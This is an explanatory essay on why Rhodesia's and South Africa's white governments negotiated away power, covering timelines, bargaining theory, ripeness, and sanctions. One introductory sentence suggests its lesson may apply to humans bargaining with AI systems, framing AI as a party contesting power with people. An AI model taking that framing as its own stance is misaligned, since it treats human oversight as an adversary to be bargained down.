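# Why and when the white minorities of Rhodesia and South Africa chose to negotiate

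## Two white minorities and how they came to negotiate

Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, and South Africa were the last two countries in Africa where a local white minority governed a black majority. Both white governments gave up power through negotiation, without their armies having surrendered. Rhodesia's government accepted the principle of majority rule in September 1976 and gave up power under a settlement of December 1979. South Africa's government opened talks in 1990 with the African National Congress (ANC), the country's main liberation movement, and lost power at the election of April 1994. Majority rule here means that black citizens vote on equal terms in choosing the government.

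Historians disagree about why the two governments gave way. Some point to wars that neither side could win, others to sanctions and the loss of foreign capital. Explanations for Rhodesia also include pressure from South Africa, and those for South Africa include the end of the Cold War. Another argument, about timing, is that a dominant minority gets its best terms by settling while it still holds decisive power. If this is right, it may apply to other groups that hold power and expect to lose it, perhaps including humans who one day have to bargain with AI systems.

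### What each minority held

In the autumn of 1976, *Time* magazine reported that Rhodesia had 274,000 whites and 6.1 million blacks, a ratio of one to 22. In *Racial Discrimination and Repression in Southern Rhodesia*, the International Commission of Jurists (1976) calculated from official statistics that between 35 and 40 per cent of the whites had arrived since 1965.

This 4 per cent of the population controlled parliament. Under the constitution of 1969 Europeans had 50 of the 66 seats in the lower house. Africans had the other 16, and chiefs and tribal leaders filled half of those. The eight Africans elected by popular vote in 1970 received 2,279 votes between them. The number of African seats could rise as Africans paid a larger share of income tax, but only until it equalled the number of white seats.

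The government also divided the land by race. The Land Tenure Act of 1969 set aside 45 million acres for whites and the same for Africans, which came to roughly 150 acres for each white person and seven or eight for each African. The white half had almost all the best farmland and was closer to the railways. According to the jurists' figures for 1974, "European" employees (a category that included Asians and people of mixed race) earned an average of 4,480 Rhodesian dollars a year, while Africans earned 401. White officers commanded the army and the police. Many black volunteers served under them, but the government did not conscript black men until shortly before the end of the war.

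South Africa's white minority was far larger. Time put it at 4.3 million people in 1976, or 17 per cent of the population. The share then fell because the black population was growing faster. Country Studies' *Population*, part of a Library of Congress survey, gives 12.6 per cent for 1994. So whites made up about 13 per cent of the population around 1990, when The World Factbook (1990) put the total at 39.5 million.

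White South Africans too controlled the army, the police and parliament, and white-owned companies held most of the mines, banks and factories. Apartheid, the official system of racial separation, restricted black people to about 13 per cent of the land. The government planned to turn the "homelands" on that land into nominally independent states and make every black South African a citizen of one, which would have removed any claim to vote in South Africa itself. The Independent reported that in 1987 the state spent about £500 million on schooling for a million white children and roughly the same sum for five million black children.

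The two minorities' situations differed in two ways that shaped what came later. White South Africans had been on the continent for more than 300 years and, as a group, had no other country to go to, while a white Rhodesian who had come from Britain in 1968 could go back. White Rhodesians were already leaving. Time reported a net gain of 1,510 whites in the first eight months of 1975 and a net loss of 4,030 in the same months of 1976. The second difference was that South Africa was a sovereign state, while Rhodesia was legally a British colony in rebellion and by 1976 depended on South Africa for trade and arms. This made South Africa its patron, meaning an outside state whose supplies or protection a government needs to survive.

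### Rhodesia, 1965 to 1980

The rebellion began because Britain would not grant Rhodesia independence without guarantees of progress towards majority rule, and Ian Smith, the farmer who became prime minister in 1964, refused to give them. Two guerrilla movements fought his government, ZAPU under Joshua Nkomo and ZANU, which Robert Mugabe came to lead. In 1976 the two men joined forces as the Patriotic Front. John Vorster, South Africa's prime minister from 1966 to 1978, was Smith's most important ally.

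- **11 November 1965:** Smith's government declared independence without Britain's consent. Historians call this the unilateral declaration of independence, or UDI.
- **1966 to 1972:** Smith negotiated with British governments in three rounds. The last produced an agreement, which fell when a British commission found that Africans overwhelmingly rejected it.
- **December 1972:** The guerrilla war began in earnest.
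- **April 1974:** A military coup in Portugal opened the way to independence for its colonies Mozambique and Angola the following year.
- **March 1976:** Mozambique closed its border with Rhodesia. Talks between Smith and Nkomo broke down.
- **24 September 1976:** Smith announced, after meeting Vorster and the American secretary of state Henry Kissinger, that his government accepted majority rule within two years.
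- **Late 1976:** A conference in Geneva failed to produce an interim government.
- **3 March 1978:** Smith signed an "internal settlement" with black leaders inside the country, chief among them Bishop Abel Muzorewa. The Patriotic Front took no part.
- **April to June 1979:** Muzorewa's party won an election in which whites kept 28 of the 100 seats, and he became prime minister of a state with the name Zimbabwe Rhodesia.
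- **21 December 1979:** Muzorewa, Nkomo, Mugabe and the British government signed the Lancaster House Agreement in London.
- **18 April 1980:** Zimbabwe became independent under Mugabe, whose party had won 57 of the 100 seats.

The date white rule ended in Rhodesia depends on what one counts. DispatchLIVE's *Forty years ago Zimbabwe was born* (2020) puts it in June 1979, when Muzorewa's state came into being. But the guerrillas kept fighting and other countries refused to recognise that state, so the white minority had given up the prime minister's office without getting the peace or recognition it wanted in exchange.

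### South Africa, 1984 to 1994

P.W. Botha led South Africa from 1978 to 1989, first as prime minister and then as state president. His successor, F.W. de Klerk, was a lawyer and long-serving minister whom colleagues saw as a moderate conservative. Both headed the Afrikaner-led National Party, which had governed since 1948. Nelson Mandela, the ANC's most prominent leader, had been in prison since 1962.

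- **September 1984:** Revolt broke out in the black townships south of Johannesburg. A new constitution had just given Indian South Africans and "coloureds" (the official term for people of mixed descent) their own chambers of parliament, and black South Africans nothing.
- **1986:** Botha declared a nationwide state of emergency. The United States Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act, which imposed sanctions.
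- **July 1987:** Afrikaner intellectuals met the ANC in Dakar, Senegal. In these years officials also held secret talks with Mandela in prison.
- **1989:** Botha had a stroke on 18 January and gave up the party leadership on 2 February. De Klerk succeeded him, and became president in September.
- **February 1990:** De Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC and released Mandela.
- **May to August 1990:** The government and the ANC signed two agreements, the Groote Schuur Minute and the Pretoria Minute. In the second the ANC suspended its armed struggle.
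- **June 1991:** The government repealed the laws that divided land by race and the law that registered every newborn by race.
- **September 1991:** Twenty-seven political organisations and governments signed a National Peace Accord. The violence continued.
- **March 1992:** White voters backed continued negotiation in a referendum.
- **Late 1993:** The negotiators agreed on an interim constitution.
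- **April 1994:** The ANC won the first election in which all adults could vote for a single government. Mandela became president in May.

### Three separate decisions

The claim that a minority "chose to negotiate" can mean that its leaders agreed to talk, accepted majority rule, or accepted a particular set of terms. Accounts of both countries often fail to distinguish these decisions, which can be years apart.

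Smith was willing to talk long before he was willing to concede much. He was in talks with Nkomo early in 1976, but in March, when those talks collapsed, Time quoted him as saying that Rhodesia had never had a policy to "hand over our country to any black majority" and that, as far as he was concerned, it never would. We can infer little about a government's intentions from such talks, which may even be a way of putting off a decision.

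Six months later Smith accepted the principle. According to the summary of his broadcast in Learning on Screen's *Rhodesia accepts proposals for black majority rule* (1976), he made the concession subject to an end to sanctions and guerrilla attacks. Whites would also have institutional safeguards. Kissinger (1976), in *Telegram From Secretary of State Kissinger to the President's Assistant*, reported that they would hold half the places on a Council of State, which would supervise the drafting of the new constitution. Smith told his listeners that whites would also keep the ministries of defence and of law and order. The presidents of five African states that backed the guerrillas rejected this version of the deal within days.

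By 5 November Smith was redefining majority rule. Reuters' *Rhodesia* (1976) records a news conference in which he said that he had promised "responsible majority rule", and that he could go along with African majority rule on his own definition, since he was an African himself. The usual date of September 1976 is therefore right for the announcement, but much less secure as the date when white Rhodesia's leaders reconciled themselves to a black government chosen by the voters. The terms on which they finally gave up power came more than three years later.

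In South Africa the first decision is hard to date, because officials were meeting Mandela in secret while the government still publicly refused to deal with the ANC. De Klerk knew nothing of those meetings until he became party leader, according to *De Klerk Becomes President, Mandela Walks Free* (2022). The second decision is also hard to date. De Klerk accepted a vote for every adult early on, but he insisted on protecting the "rights of minorities", and Country Studies' *The Quest for Peace* records that the ANC saw the phrase as a ploy to preserve white control. Until the parties settled the terms in 1993, it was unclear whether an elected majority would be free to govern.

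Both white minorities were divided, so a deal that seemed to serve white interests was of no use to either leader if his own side would remove him for signing it. Smith had to win over his cabinet and then his party's members of parliament, and he had his senior commanders briefed on the terms before the broadcast. De Klerk faced conservatives who demanded his resignation and a liberal wing that told him to go faster.

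### Leverage and the outside option

Two ideas from the study of bargaining help to sort out the explanations. The first is the outside option, which is what a party expects to get if there is no agreement. It sets the worst deal that party will accept. Suppose the lease on a baker's shop is running out, and she could move to an empty shop for £1,000 a month in total. She will pay at most £1,000 to stay. If another tenant would pay her landlord £800, he will not accept less than that from her. Any rent between £800 and £1,000 leaves both of them better off than parting.

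Leverage is one side's ability to make the other worse off for refusing its terms. If the landlord can turn the baker out in the week before Christmas, she will lose her best trade of the year by holding out, and she may agree to £1,100. If she can take her ovens with her and leave him with an expensive refit, he may settle for £700. Somebody else may also rent the shop round the corner while they argue, which would weaken her position even though the landlord had done nothing.

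A white government's outside option was the future it expected without a settlement, with more years of fighting and sanctions, more emigration, and eventually either survival or defeat. Its leverage was its ability to make the majority's victory slow and ruinous. The guerrillas had leverage over the government, as did any foreign state that could cut off its supplies.

People can only bargain on what they expect to happen. In a meeting record published by the CIA, Kissinger gives the American intelligence estimate that Rhodesia's whites would be overthrown within two years, with black rule no later than 1978. That forecast was too early, since Smith was still in office through 1978, but it gave a bleak picture of the whites' outside option. Kissinger wrote after the Pretoria meetings that Smith and his colleagues had "groped for alternatives" before they gave in. He was describing his own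 success, so his account deserves some caution, but one would expect people whose outside option had just got worse to look for alternatives.

The same idea helps explain how the choice to give up power could be voluntary. According to Overcoming Apartheid's *The End of Apartheid and the Birth of Democracy*, a teaching resource from Michigan State University, white South Africans "voluntarily gave up their monopoly of political power", although both sides had by then conceded a stalemate. The baker who signs at £1,000 also acts voluntarily, and she signs because her alternative is no better. The question is how each government's alternatives became so poor, or the terms on offer so tolerable, that it preferred to sign.

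A minority's "best terms" are the ones that best serve its own interests, and they may be thoroughly unjust. Kissinger reported that Smith wanted moderates such as Nkomo in charge, and conditions that would give the whites a decent future and a reason to stay. In practice, that pointed to secure farms, jobs and pensions, some control over the security forces, and a blocking minority, meaning enough reserved seats or votes to stop constitutional change.

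The majority had good reason to reject much of this. The International Commission of Jurists estimated that the 1971 agreement would have delayed majority rule until the twenty-first century. The delay strongly favoured white Rhodesians, which is why Africans rejected the agreement. Property guarantees were also hard for the majority to accept, because they protected ownership that the land laws had created. When South Africa repealed its own land laws in 1991, the new legislation gave no compensation to black people whom the state had removed from their land over the previous thirty years. It left their complaints to a special court or commission.

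## The view that neither side could win the war

One explanation is that in both Rhodesia and South Africa, the white government and its armed opponents fought until they saw that neither side could win, and then negotiated. The political scientist William Zartman developed this idea into a theory of when negotiations begin, and later writers have applied it to both countries.

### Ripeness and readiness

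Zartman (2000), in *Ripeness*, puts more weight on timing than do many students of negotiation, who assume that talks succeed when somebody finds the right proposal. He argues that the proposals that end a conflict have usually been available for a long time, and that the parties accept them only when they can no longer get what they want by acting alone.

In Zartman's theory, the moment is ripe for negotiation when two conditions hold. The first is a mutually hurting stalemate, in which each side finds that it cannot win by escalating and that the deadlock is doing it serious harm. The two sides need not suffer equally or for the same reasons. The second is a way out. Each side must believe that a negotiated solution is possible and that the other side is also willing to look for one, though neither needs to know what the solution will be.

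Suppose a factory strike has entered its third month. The firm is losing customers, the strikers are behind on their rent, and neither side can force the other to give in. If the directors believe the strike fund will run out on Friday, they will wait until Friday, even if the fund could last until spring. If the union believes the firm wants to close the factory anyway, it will see no point in talking. In both cases conditions are ripe for negotiation, but one side's beliefs keep it from negotiating.

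Zartman therefore holds that a hurting stalemate exists once leaders believe they are stuck, however flimsy the evidence, and not before. Casualties, costs and the prospect of a disaster matter because they tend to change leaders' minds. He compares a stalemate to a plateau that stretches on without relief, and a coming catastrophe to a precipice at its edge. He gives South Africa as an example of the precipice, because he thinks both sides there acted more on what they feared was coming than on the casualties they had already suffered.

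A hurting stalemate worsens what both sides can expect without a deal, and a way out is the belief that some available deal would be better. But Zartman claims only that ripeness is necessary for serious talks to begin. Leaders can miss a ripe moment, and once talks start they have to develop a settlement attractive enough to keep all the parties negotiating. He also admits that pain sometimes makes people more determined to resist. A government under pressure may come to think worse of its enemy, which gives it a better reason to hold out.

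The social psychologist Dean Pruitt reworked the theory to look at each side separately. Pruitt (2015), in *Prenegotiation Development of Optimism in Intractable Conflict*, calls a side's willingness to negotiate its "readiness", which varies by degree. Readiness rises with a side's motivation to end the conflict and with its optimism that talks will produce an agreement. A side is more motivated if it sees that it is not winning, and more motivated still if it sees that it is losing. Intolerable costs or risks also increase its motivation. Powerful outsiders can add to readiness too, and overwhelming pressure from them can bring even a pessimistic side to negotiate. A side needs less readiness to explore talks secretly than to negotiate formally.

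This version fits cases where the two sides moved at different times and for different reasons. In Rhodesia, one side had good reason to think it was losing and the other to think it would win.

### The war in Rhodesia

The war began in earnest in December 1972, at first mainly in the north-east. It spread after Mozambique became independent in 1975, because guerrillas could then cross anywhere along Rhodesia's eastern border. Rhodesian troops won most of their engagements and raided guerrilla camps in Mozambique and Zambia, but they could not stop new recruits from coming in. To cut the guerrillas off from food and information, the government forced many rural Africans into guarded villages. Most of the people who died in the war were black.

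Above all, the whites lacked men. The 274,000 whites included women, children and the old, so the army had at most some tens of thousands of white men of fighting age. It repeatedly called them up from their farms and businesses. Emigration made the shortage worse. Time's figures for the first eight months of 1976 amount to a net loss of about 1.5 per cent of the white population. Every family that left increased the burden on those who stayed, which gave them another reason to leave.

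So there were objective grounds for seeing the war as a stalemate by 1976, and Smith came to see it that way between March, when he was still saying "never" to black majority government, and his broadcast in September. In those six months the Rhodesians' view of their prospects changed much more than the war did, partly because South Africa was withdrawing military help. Pruitt's theory fits this well, since it allows for a third party putting pressure on a government that has little hope for the talks.

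Evidence that the guerrillas also thought they could not win, as Zartman's stalemate requires, is harder to find. American intelligence expected white rule to fall within two years. Guerrilla leaders who thought the same had little reason to accept a transition in which whites would run the army and the police, because they could expect to get the whole country by waiting. The Geneva conference failed, and the war went on for three more years.

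In *Peacemaking in Civil War*, the political scientist Stephen Stedman (1990) compared three failed attempts to end the Rhodesian war with one that succeeded. The first failure was the "détente" of 1974 and 1975, in which Vorster and Kenneth Kaunda, the president of Zambia, tried to bring Smith and the nationalists together. The second was Kissinger's mediation and the Geneva conference of 1976. The third was the joint initiative of the British foreign secretary David Owen and the American secretary of state Cyrus Vance in 1977 and 1978. The success was the Lancaster House conference of 1979, chaired by Lord Carrington, Owen's successor.

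Stedman's theory is less strict than Zartman's. According to Jolobe (2014), in *Getting to CODESA*, a doctoral thesis on why South Africa's talks began, Stedman held that the two sides need not both see a hurting stalemate at the same time, or give up hope of winning. They may negotiate because each expects the settlement itself to bring victory. Stedman also treated a government or guerrilla movement as a coalition rather than a single actor, with its soldiers having the decisive say. Talks therefore depend on whether the people in charge at that moment would gain from a deal. Zartman adds, drawing on Stedman's study, that a party's patrons may recognise the stalemate before the party does.

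The events of 1979 match this account better than they match a simple stalemate. Lancaster House led to an election that several parties could hope to win. Muzorewa had won one that April, which gave whites some reason to think he might do well again. Mugabe expected to beat him and did. Zambia and Mozambique, which sheltered the guerrillas, were suffering Rhodesian raids and losing trade, so they had their own reasons to want the war to end. Stedman thought it essential for mediators to take a common position. Britain ran the 1979 conference alone, whereas in 1976 an American had made the deal and a British chairman had to carry it through at Geneva.

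The whites also had no one else left to settle with. While Owen and Vance were working on their plan, Smith signed the internal settlement with Muzorewa, which promised to end the war on far easier terms. It became clear that no agreement without the Patriotic Front would bring peace only when the fighting and isolation continued after Muzorewa took office. In his comparison of South Africa and Israel, Daniel Lieberfeld includes the recognition that there was no alternative partner among five changes of mind that led the two governments to negotiate. It seems to have mattered as much in Rhodesia.

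### The revolt in South Africa

South Africa's government had far more soldiers and money than Rhodesia's, and no guerrilla army was close to threatening it. Its trouble came from the townships, where a revolt broke out in September 1984. Residents refused to pay rent and service charges, pupils left their schools, and workers stayed at home on political strikes. Crowds attacked black councillors and policemen, whom they saw as agents of the state. Much of this activity was loosely linked through the United Democratic Front, an alliance of civic, church and youth groups that opponents of the new constitution had founded in 1983.

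In *Conscripts to Their Age*, his thesis on the ANC's strategy, Howard Barrell describes late 1985 as the closest South Africa came to revolution. Uprisings were spreading from township to township, the police had lost control of many areas, and foreign banks had refused to renew their loans. The ANC called for preparations for a national insurrection, but neither the ANC nor anyone else could turn the revolt into a challenge for state power. The government had declared a partial state of emergency in 1985. It declared a national one in 1986, and by the end of that year it had regained much of its control.

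The ANC's armed wing, Umkhonto we Sizwe, contributed less to the township revolt than its reputation suggests. According to Jolobe, 43 of its guerrillas were killed or arrested in 1983, about three for every four attacks it carried out. In March 1984 Mozambique signed the Nkomati Accord with South Africa and stopped letting the ANC operate from its territory. More than a hundred fighters had to leave at once. Many ended up in Swaziland, where local police and South African agents worked together to hunt them. The armed wing thus lost its secure eastern route into South Africa shortly before the revolt began.

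A month or so after Nkomati, the leaders of the neighbouring states the ANC depended on told it they would prefer a negotiated settlement. At a conference in Kabwe, Zambia, in June 1985, the ANC decided to put political struggle ahead of armed struggle. Its president, Oliver Tambo, had a small team working on diplomacy and a possible constitution.

Jolobe concludes that the ANC's patrons saw a hurting stalemate but the ANC did not. The ANC added talks to its options while still hoping for its preferred outcome. Barrell puts the change later, writing that ANC members often considered negotiating dishonourable until the failed insurrection and found it plausible only gradually from 1986. He adds that the ANC had more than once resolved to reduce the role of armed struggle but had seldom done so, so the Kabwe decision may be weak evidence of what most members believed.

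The evidence is clearer by 1989, when the ANC's leadership admitted to its own members that it could not significantly escalate the armed struggle. It was also losing the Soviet support on which that struggle relied. Some in the armed wing wanted to fight until the whites were beaten, but they lost the argument. The ANC's military case for talking was that after nearly thirty years it had no prospect of defeating the South African army, and the one popular revolt on a revolutionary scale had not brought down the state.

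The government's side had meanwhile gained what Zartman calls a way out. An executive at a British mining company arranged secret meetings in England between ANC officials and white academics close to the government. Nelson Mandela, still a prisoner, had about fifty conciliatory meetings with officials. Pruitt thinks the two channels mattered because they carried the same message, which made each more believable. In England the ANC's representatives insisted on equal votes for all, but offered reassurance on most of the whites' worries about their economic and cultural future. Pruitt also points out that each side had come to need the other, since white leaders thought only the ANC could calm the townships and persuade other countries to lift sanctions, and the ANC could not get a new constitution without white cooperation.

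### Giliomee's objection

The Afrikaner historian Hermann Giliomee thinks this account of a deadlock is too simple. He argues that in 1989 the South African government had not been defeated and was not about to be. *Surrender without Defeat* (Giliomee 1997) maintains that under P.W. Botha, or several of his possible successors, the National Party could and would have dominated the country into the next century.

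He has a good deal of evidence. The army was stronger than the forces of any other African state or any liberation movement, and it could conscript every white man. The emergency had restored order in most places. South African exporters were finding new markets, and forecasters expected the economy to grow by 2 or 3 per cent a year. Mangosuthu Buthelezi, the Zulu leader who opposed the ANC's armed struggle, said in 1987 that after 25 years every bridge in the country was still standing. Whites also still seemed willing to fight. In a 1989 survey, 44 per cent of Afrikaner students said they would physically resist an ANC government.

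Even Joe Slovo, the ANC's chief strategist, wrote during the later negotiations that the enemy had not been defeated. Elsewhere, Giliomee cites a CIA assessment from January 1989 that the security services could prolong white rule until deep into the next century. News24's book extract *The Rise and Demise of the Afrikaners* (2019) reports that De Klerk agreed in a 2002 television programme that he could have stayed in power for at least ten more years, but said that doing so would have been "devoid of morality".

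A stalemate cannot fully explain why a government chose to negotiate if it could have held on for another decade. Giliomee gives more weight to what Afrikaner leaders believed. They had supported apartheid as a way for a small people to survive, but by the late 1980s they no longer thought it could do this for a shrinking minority. De Klerk also expected to share power with the ANC for a long time, because he thought the ANC would find his party indispensable. On this view, he misjudged a negotiation he could have postponed.

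### Control without consent

The best reply is that a government can hold on to power without being able to govern, and much of the evidence for this comes from Giliomee's own essay. The government had looked for moderate black leaders with a following who would negotiate a constitution with it, and had found none. The revolt had destroyed the standing of the black councillors who ran the townships on the government's behalf. Mike Louw, then a senior officer in the National Intelligence Service, told Giliomee in 1994 that the situation had not been out of hand anywhere, but that "politically and morally we were losing".

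The white share of the population, which had held steady at 20 per cent from 1910 to 1960, had also fallen to 15 per cent by 1985, and both the state and private firms were short of skilled white staff. The economy grew by only 1.6 per cent a year between 1975 and 1991 while the population grew by 3 per cent, and income per head fell by about a quarter in real terms. A government in this position can put down repeated revolts, but each one leaves it with less money and fewer people to deal with the next.

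Johan Mostert, a former senior official of the intelligence service, makes the same case in *There was no alternative to negotiations*. He says the calm of the late 1980s misled white South Africans because it depended on emergency rule that the government did not dare to lift. The police commissioner had told ministers that his force was at its limit. Intelligence officials compared the country to a pot boiling over and told the State Security Council that pressing down the lid no longer worked. They feared the ANC's guerrillas, whom Mostert calls militarily insignificant, far less than boycotts, strikes and mass defiance.

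Mostert is defending his old service, which had argued for negotiation, and his evidence does not fully support the claim in his title. He concedes that South Africa could probably have held out longer against peaceful pressure alone. He feared that a sudden event would set off more unrest than the police could contain. His fear was reasonable, but it was a forecast, and the CIA's forecast of the same year was quite different.

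The two positions are closer than they look. Giliomee agrees that the state was in serious trouble, and Mostert agrees that its army was unbeaten. Zartman's definition requires only that neither side can escalate to victory and that both are suffering, even if neither is near defeat. South Africa met these conditions from about 1986. The government could have used more force, but, as Barrell points out, an all-out campaign to crush the opposition had become politically, economically and diplomatically unworkable.

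Giliomee's objection does hold against the stronger claim that the government had no choice. Without negotiating, it could have stayed in power for several more years, in a country that was getting poorer and harder to run. De Klerk rejected that prospect, which Botha had accepted on much the same facts. The Mail & Guardian quotes Giliomee as saying that the whole transition would have come ten years later if Botha had stayed. Nobody can verify that number, but if it is even roughly right, the military situation would have allowed the government to delay talks for years.

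### Whether anyone can recognise a ripe moment in advance

An old complaint about Zartman's theory is that it is circular, because if talks begin, the moment was ripe, and if they do not, either it was not ripe or nobody noticed. Several academic critics have made this complaint, and John Paul Lederach, who has mediated in several civil wars, compares ripeness to a rear-view mirror.

Zartman replies that he defines ripeness separately from its results. A researcher can look for leaders who say they are in pain, stuck and unable to bear the losses that escalating would bring, and can compare their statements with casualties and other losses. If leaders also say that a deal looks possible, the moment is ripe, whether or not anybody takes advantage of it. He does not claim to predict when a moment will become ripe.

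A fair test of the theory uses only what people said before the talks. In Rhodesia, Smith's "never" of March 1976 was a clear sign that the moment was not ripe, and his talks with Nkomo had just collapsed. By September the white side showed the signs that Zartman lists, but the guerrillas and their backers did not, so an observer could have expected Geneva to fail. The theory does reasonably well here without hindsight.

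There is also good early evidence from South Africa. In mid-1986 the Afrikaner Broederbond, a secret society that linked the government to the Afrikaner elite, told its members that the greatest risk was "not taking any risks" and that excluding black people from politics had become a threat to Afrikaner survival. The ANC made its admission to its members in 1989, and Mostert says he briefed de Klerk and his ministers on the security crisis that November. All of this happened before the speech of February 1990.

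Jolobe's finding is a harder problem for Zartman's theory. If the ANC began to consider negotiation without seeing a hurting stalemate, then the condition Zartman calls necessary was missing at that stage. The theory could still hold if we count the ANC's patrons, as Stedman did for Rhodesia, but this makes the condition easier to satisfy, since with enough patrons and factions someone will nearly always see a hurting stalemate. Pruitt gives a better answer, which is that the ANC needed only a little readiness to start exploring talks in 1985 and had much more by 1989.

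Neither version of the theory can predict when negotiations will begin. Someone who read the Broederbond's circular in 1986 could have concluded that Afrikaner leaders were looking for a way out and that earlier talks would probably have failed, but could not have used the theory to tell whether to expect negotiations in 1987 or in 1997.

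## The view that sanctions and lost capital forced the change

De Klerk's army could have kept him in power for years, so many writers look to the economy to explain his decision to negotiate. By 1989 South Africa's main customers had stopped buying some of its goods, well-known foreign companies had sold their businesses there, and foreign banks had largely stopped lending. Rhodesia had been under compulsory United Nations sanctions for thirteen years when the parties signed the Lancaster House Agreement. Supporters of sanctions count both countries as successes, but several economists think the damage was too small, or came at the wrong time, to explain either decision.

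### How lost income becomes a concession

Sanctions can make a country poorer without changing its government's mind. In 1967 the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, using Rhodesia as his example, set out the usual account of how they might do both. In this account, sanctions cut what a country earns from foreign trade, the loss spreads to the rest of the economy, and people who are worse off turn against the policy that provoked the sanctions. According to the historian Alois Mlambo's summary of the theory in *Prelude to the 1979 Lancaster House Constitutional Conference on Rhodesia* (2005), a country is most vulnerable if it trades a great deal, mostly in one product and with one partner.

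Rhodesia depended heavily on exports, which brought in about 40 per cent of its national income in 1965. Tobacco made up some 30 per cent of exports, and Britain and Zambia together bought nearly half of all exports. Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, expected the rebellion to collapse in "weeks rather than months".

However, a government that rations imports can decide who goes without. It can also tell voters that foreigners are attacking them, and Galtung warned that people might then rally behind the government. For economic pressure to work, a group the government relies on has to decide that its losses will continue until the policy changes, and has to be strong enough to push the government to change it.

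Before Rhodesia's unilateral declaration of independence (UDI), the manufacturers' association warned that it would be catastrophic for industry, and the chambers of commerce and the tobacco growers opposed it too. Afterwards, the associations promised to keep up production. The government now controlled foreign currency and import licences, so a factory owner who quarrelled with it could lose his raw materials. Tobacco farmers were the whites with most to lose, and the government paid them to switch to other crops. Much of the burden of sanctions fell on rural Africans and migrant workers, who had almost no say in elections.

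### Rhodesia's boom

In November 1965 the UN Security Council recommended that all states break off economic relations with Rhodesia. In December 1966 it made sanctions compulsory for goods including oil, arms, vehicles and Rhodesia's chief exports, and in May 1968 extended them to nearly all trade.

Smith's government had a year's warning of sanctions. Before declaring independence, it waited for farmers to sell the 1964–65 tobacco crop, built up stocks of petrol, and moved more than half its foreign reserves out of Britain's reach. Afterwards it stopped repaying over £160 million in loans that Britain had guaranteed. Rhodesia had been paying more to Britain each year than it received, so the financial break saved it money.

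South Africa refused to apply the sanctions, and so did Portugal, which still ruled Mozambique. Rhodesian exporters sent goods through South Africa and Mozambique with papers that gave a false origin. A British-owned firm mined asbestos in Rhodesia and shipped it from Lourenço Marques, now Maputo, as a South African product.

Oil reached Rhodesia through intermediaries. Mlambo describes how Shell BP's South African company sold fuel from the Durban refinery to independent dealers, who sold it to a Rhodesian purchasing agency, which sold it to Shell BP's company in Rhodesia. The Royal Navy patrolled off the Mozambican port of Beira to stop tankers, so the oil went to other Mozambican ports. By 1978 a UN committee had a list of 593 companies accused of breaking the sanctions, 444 of them British, and Britain had prosecuted 34. From 1972 an American law, the Byrd Amendment, openly allowed imports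 of Rhodesian chrome.

Sanctions hurt Rhodesia's economy at first. Exports fell by 39 per cent in 1966, and in 1968 they were still worth little more than half their 1965 value. Tobacco production fell from 110 million kilograms in the season of UDI to 60 million four years later, and the country's two car-assembly plants closed.

The economy then recovered. About a quarter of industrial capacity had been idle in 1965, and the scarcity of foreign goods left local manufacturers with little competition. Their output rose by 88 per cent between 1965 and 1975, while the economy grew by about 8 per cent a year from 1967 to 1974. White shoppers complained about shortages of whisky, razor blades and tights for tall women. Hoogvelt and Child (1973) compared the blockade to the wars and depressions that, according to the economist Andre Gunder Frank, loosen poor countries' ties to rich ones.

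Harry Strack, Margaret Doxey and other early students of the sanctions concluded from this that the measures had failed. Strack thought they had made matters worse by uniting the whites and hardening their resistance. This judgement is hard to fault for the years up to 1974.

### What changed after 1975

In *When Sanctions Worked* (1988), William Minter and Elizabeth Schmidt disputed the view that sanctions on Rhodesia had failed. According to Mlambo, they argued that the boom hid damage that took a decade to show. By the mid-1970s, Rhodesian factories had replaced most of the imports that were easy to replace, and further growth needed foreign capital and machinery. Existing equipment was wearing out, and companies could not get spare parts.

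Evading sanctions also became harder. Mozambique's independence in 1975 deprived Rhodesia of the Portuguese officials who had helped disguise its trade. When the new government closed the border in March 1976, Rhodesia lost the ports that had handled much of that trade. Zambia had closed its own border in 1973, so Rhodesia's trade now depended on routes through South Africa. In 1977 the United States stopped buying Rhodesian chrome. Middlemen had always charged for breaking sanctions, and their mark-ups on oil became much harder to afford once the world price had risen.

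The British diplomat Robin Renwick too judged the sanctions a failure, but he calculated that Rhodesia's output fell by more than 12 per cent in real terms between 1975 and 1978, and income per head by 20 per cent. Export prices had fallen by 30 per cent relative to import prices.

It is much harder to say how much of this was due to sanctions. The economists Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott put their cost to Rhodesia at $130 million a year. This was a serious cost, though Mlambo cites the figure as part of the case that sanctions did little harm. Rhodesia's exports in 1965 were worth £142 million. If that was 40 per cent of national income, then national income was about £355 million, or just under $1 billion at the exchange rate of the time, and a loss of $130 million would have been 13 per cent of it. The share was smaller in the larger economy of the 1970s.

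Eddie Cross, the chief economist of Rhodesia's Agricultural Marketing Authority, gave a far higher estimate. He held that income per head in 1979 would have been 42 per cent higher without sanctions. The figure depends on how fast one assumes the economy would have grown without them. Cross in effect blamed sanctions for the entire slump after 1975 and for several years of lost growth. Income per head fell by a fifth in that slump. If it had stayed level, it would have been 25 per cent higher in 1979 than it was, and to be 42 per cent higher it would also have had to grow by about 3 per cent a year.

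This view gives too much weight to sanctions and lost capital in Rhodesia, because the war was also doing great damage. Rhodesia's defence budget was seven times as large in 1977–78 as in 1971–72, and call-ups disrupted farms and factories. The world recession and higher oil prices would have hurt Rhodesia even without sanctions.

Sanctions and the war also made each other worse. Rhodesia could not borrow abroad, so it had to pay for its army out of shrinking exports, and Minter and Schmidt argue that unemployment caused by sanctions led more Africans to support the guerrillas. If they are right, even perfect figures would not allow anyone to neatly separate the damage done by sanctions from the damage done by the war.

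Mlambo concludes that sanctions were a significant cause of the settlement but not necessarily the most important one. The evidence supports this. He also proposes judging sanctions by whether they achieved their aims of ending UDI and bringing majority rule, both of which eventually happened. That test is too easy, since any policy still in force in 1979 would pass it. Smith provided better evidence when he made the lifting of sanctions a condition of the concession he announced in September 1976. He would have had little reason to ask for this if sanctions were as harmless as his supporters claimed.

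### Trade sanctions on South Africa

Foreigners put economic pressure on South Africa in three ways. Governments restricted trade, companies sold their South African businesses, and banks refused to renew their loans. The three did different kinds of harm, and only the trade restrictions were mainly the work of governments, though people often call all three "sanctions".

The United States, Britain and France opposed broad sanctions for decades. Arab oil producers declared an oil embargo in 1973, though Iran went on supplying South Africa at first, and the UN made an arms embargo compulsory in 1977. Most of the important trade measures came in the autumn of 1986. The European Community banned imports of South African iron, steel and gold coins, and Japan banned imports of iron and steel. In October the US Congress overrode President Reagan's veto to pass the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act,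 which banned imports of South African iron, steel, uranium, textiles and farm produce, along with most goods from state-owned firms.

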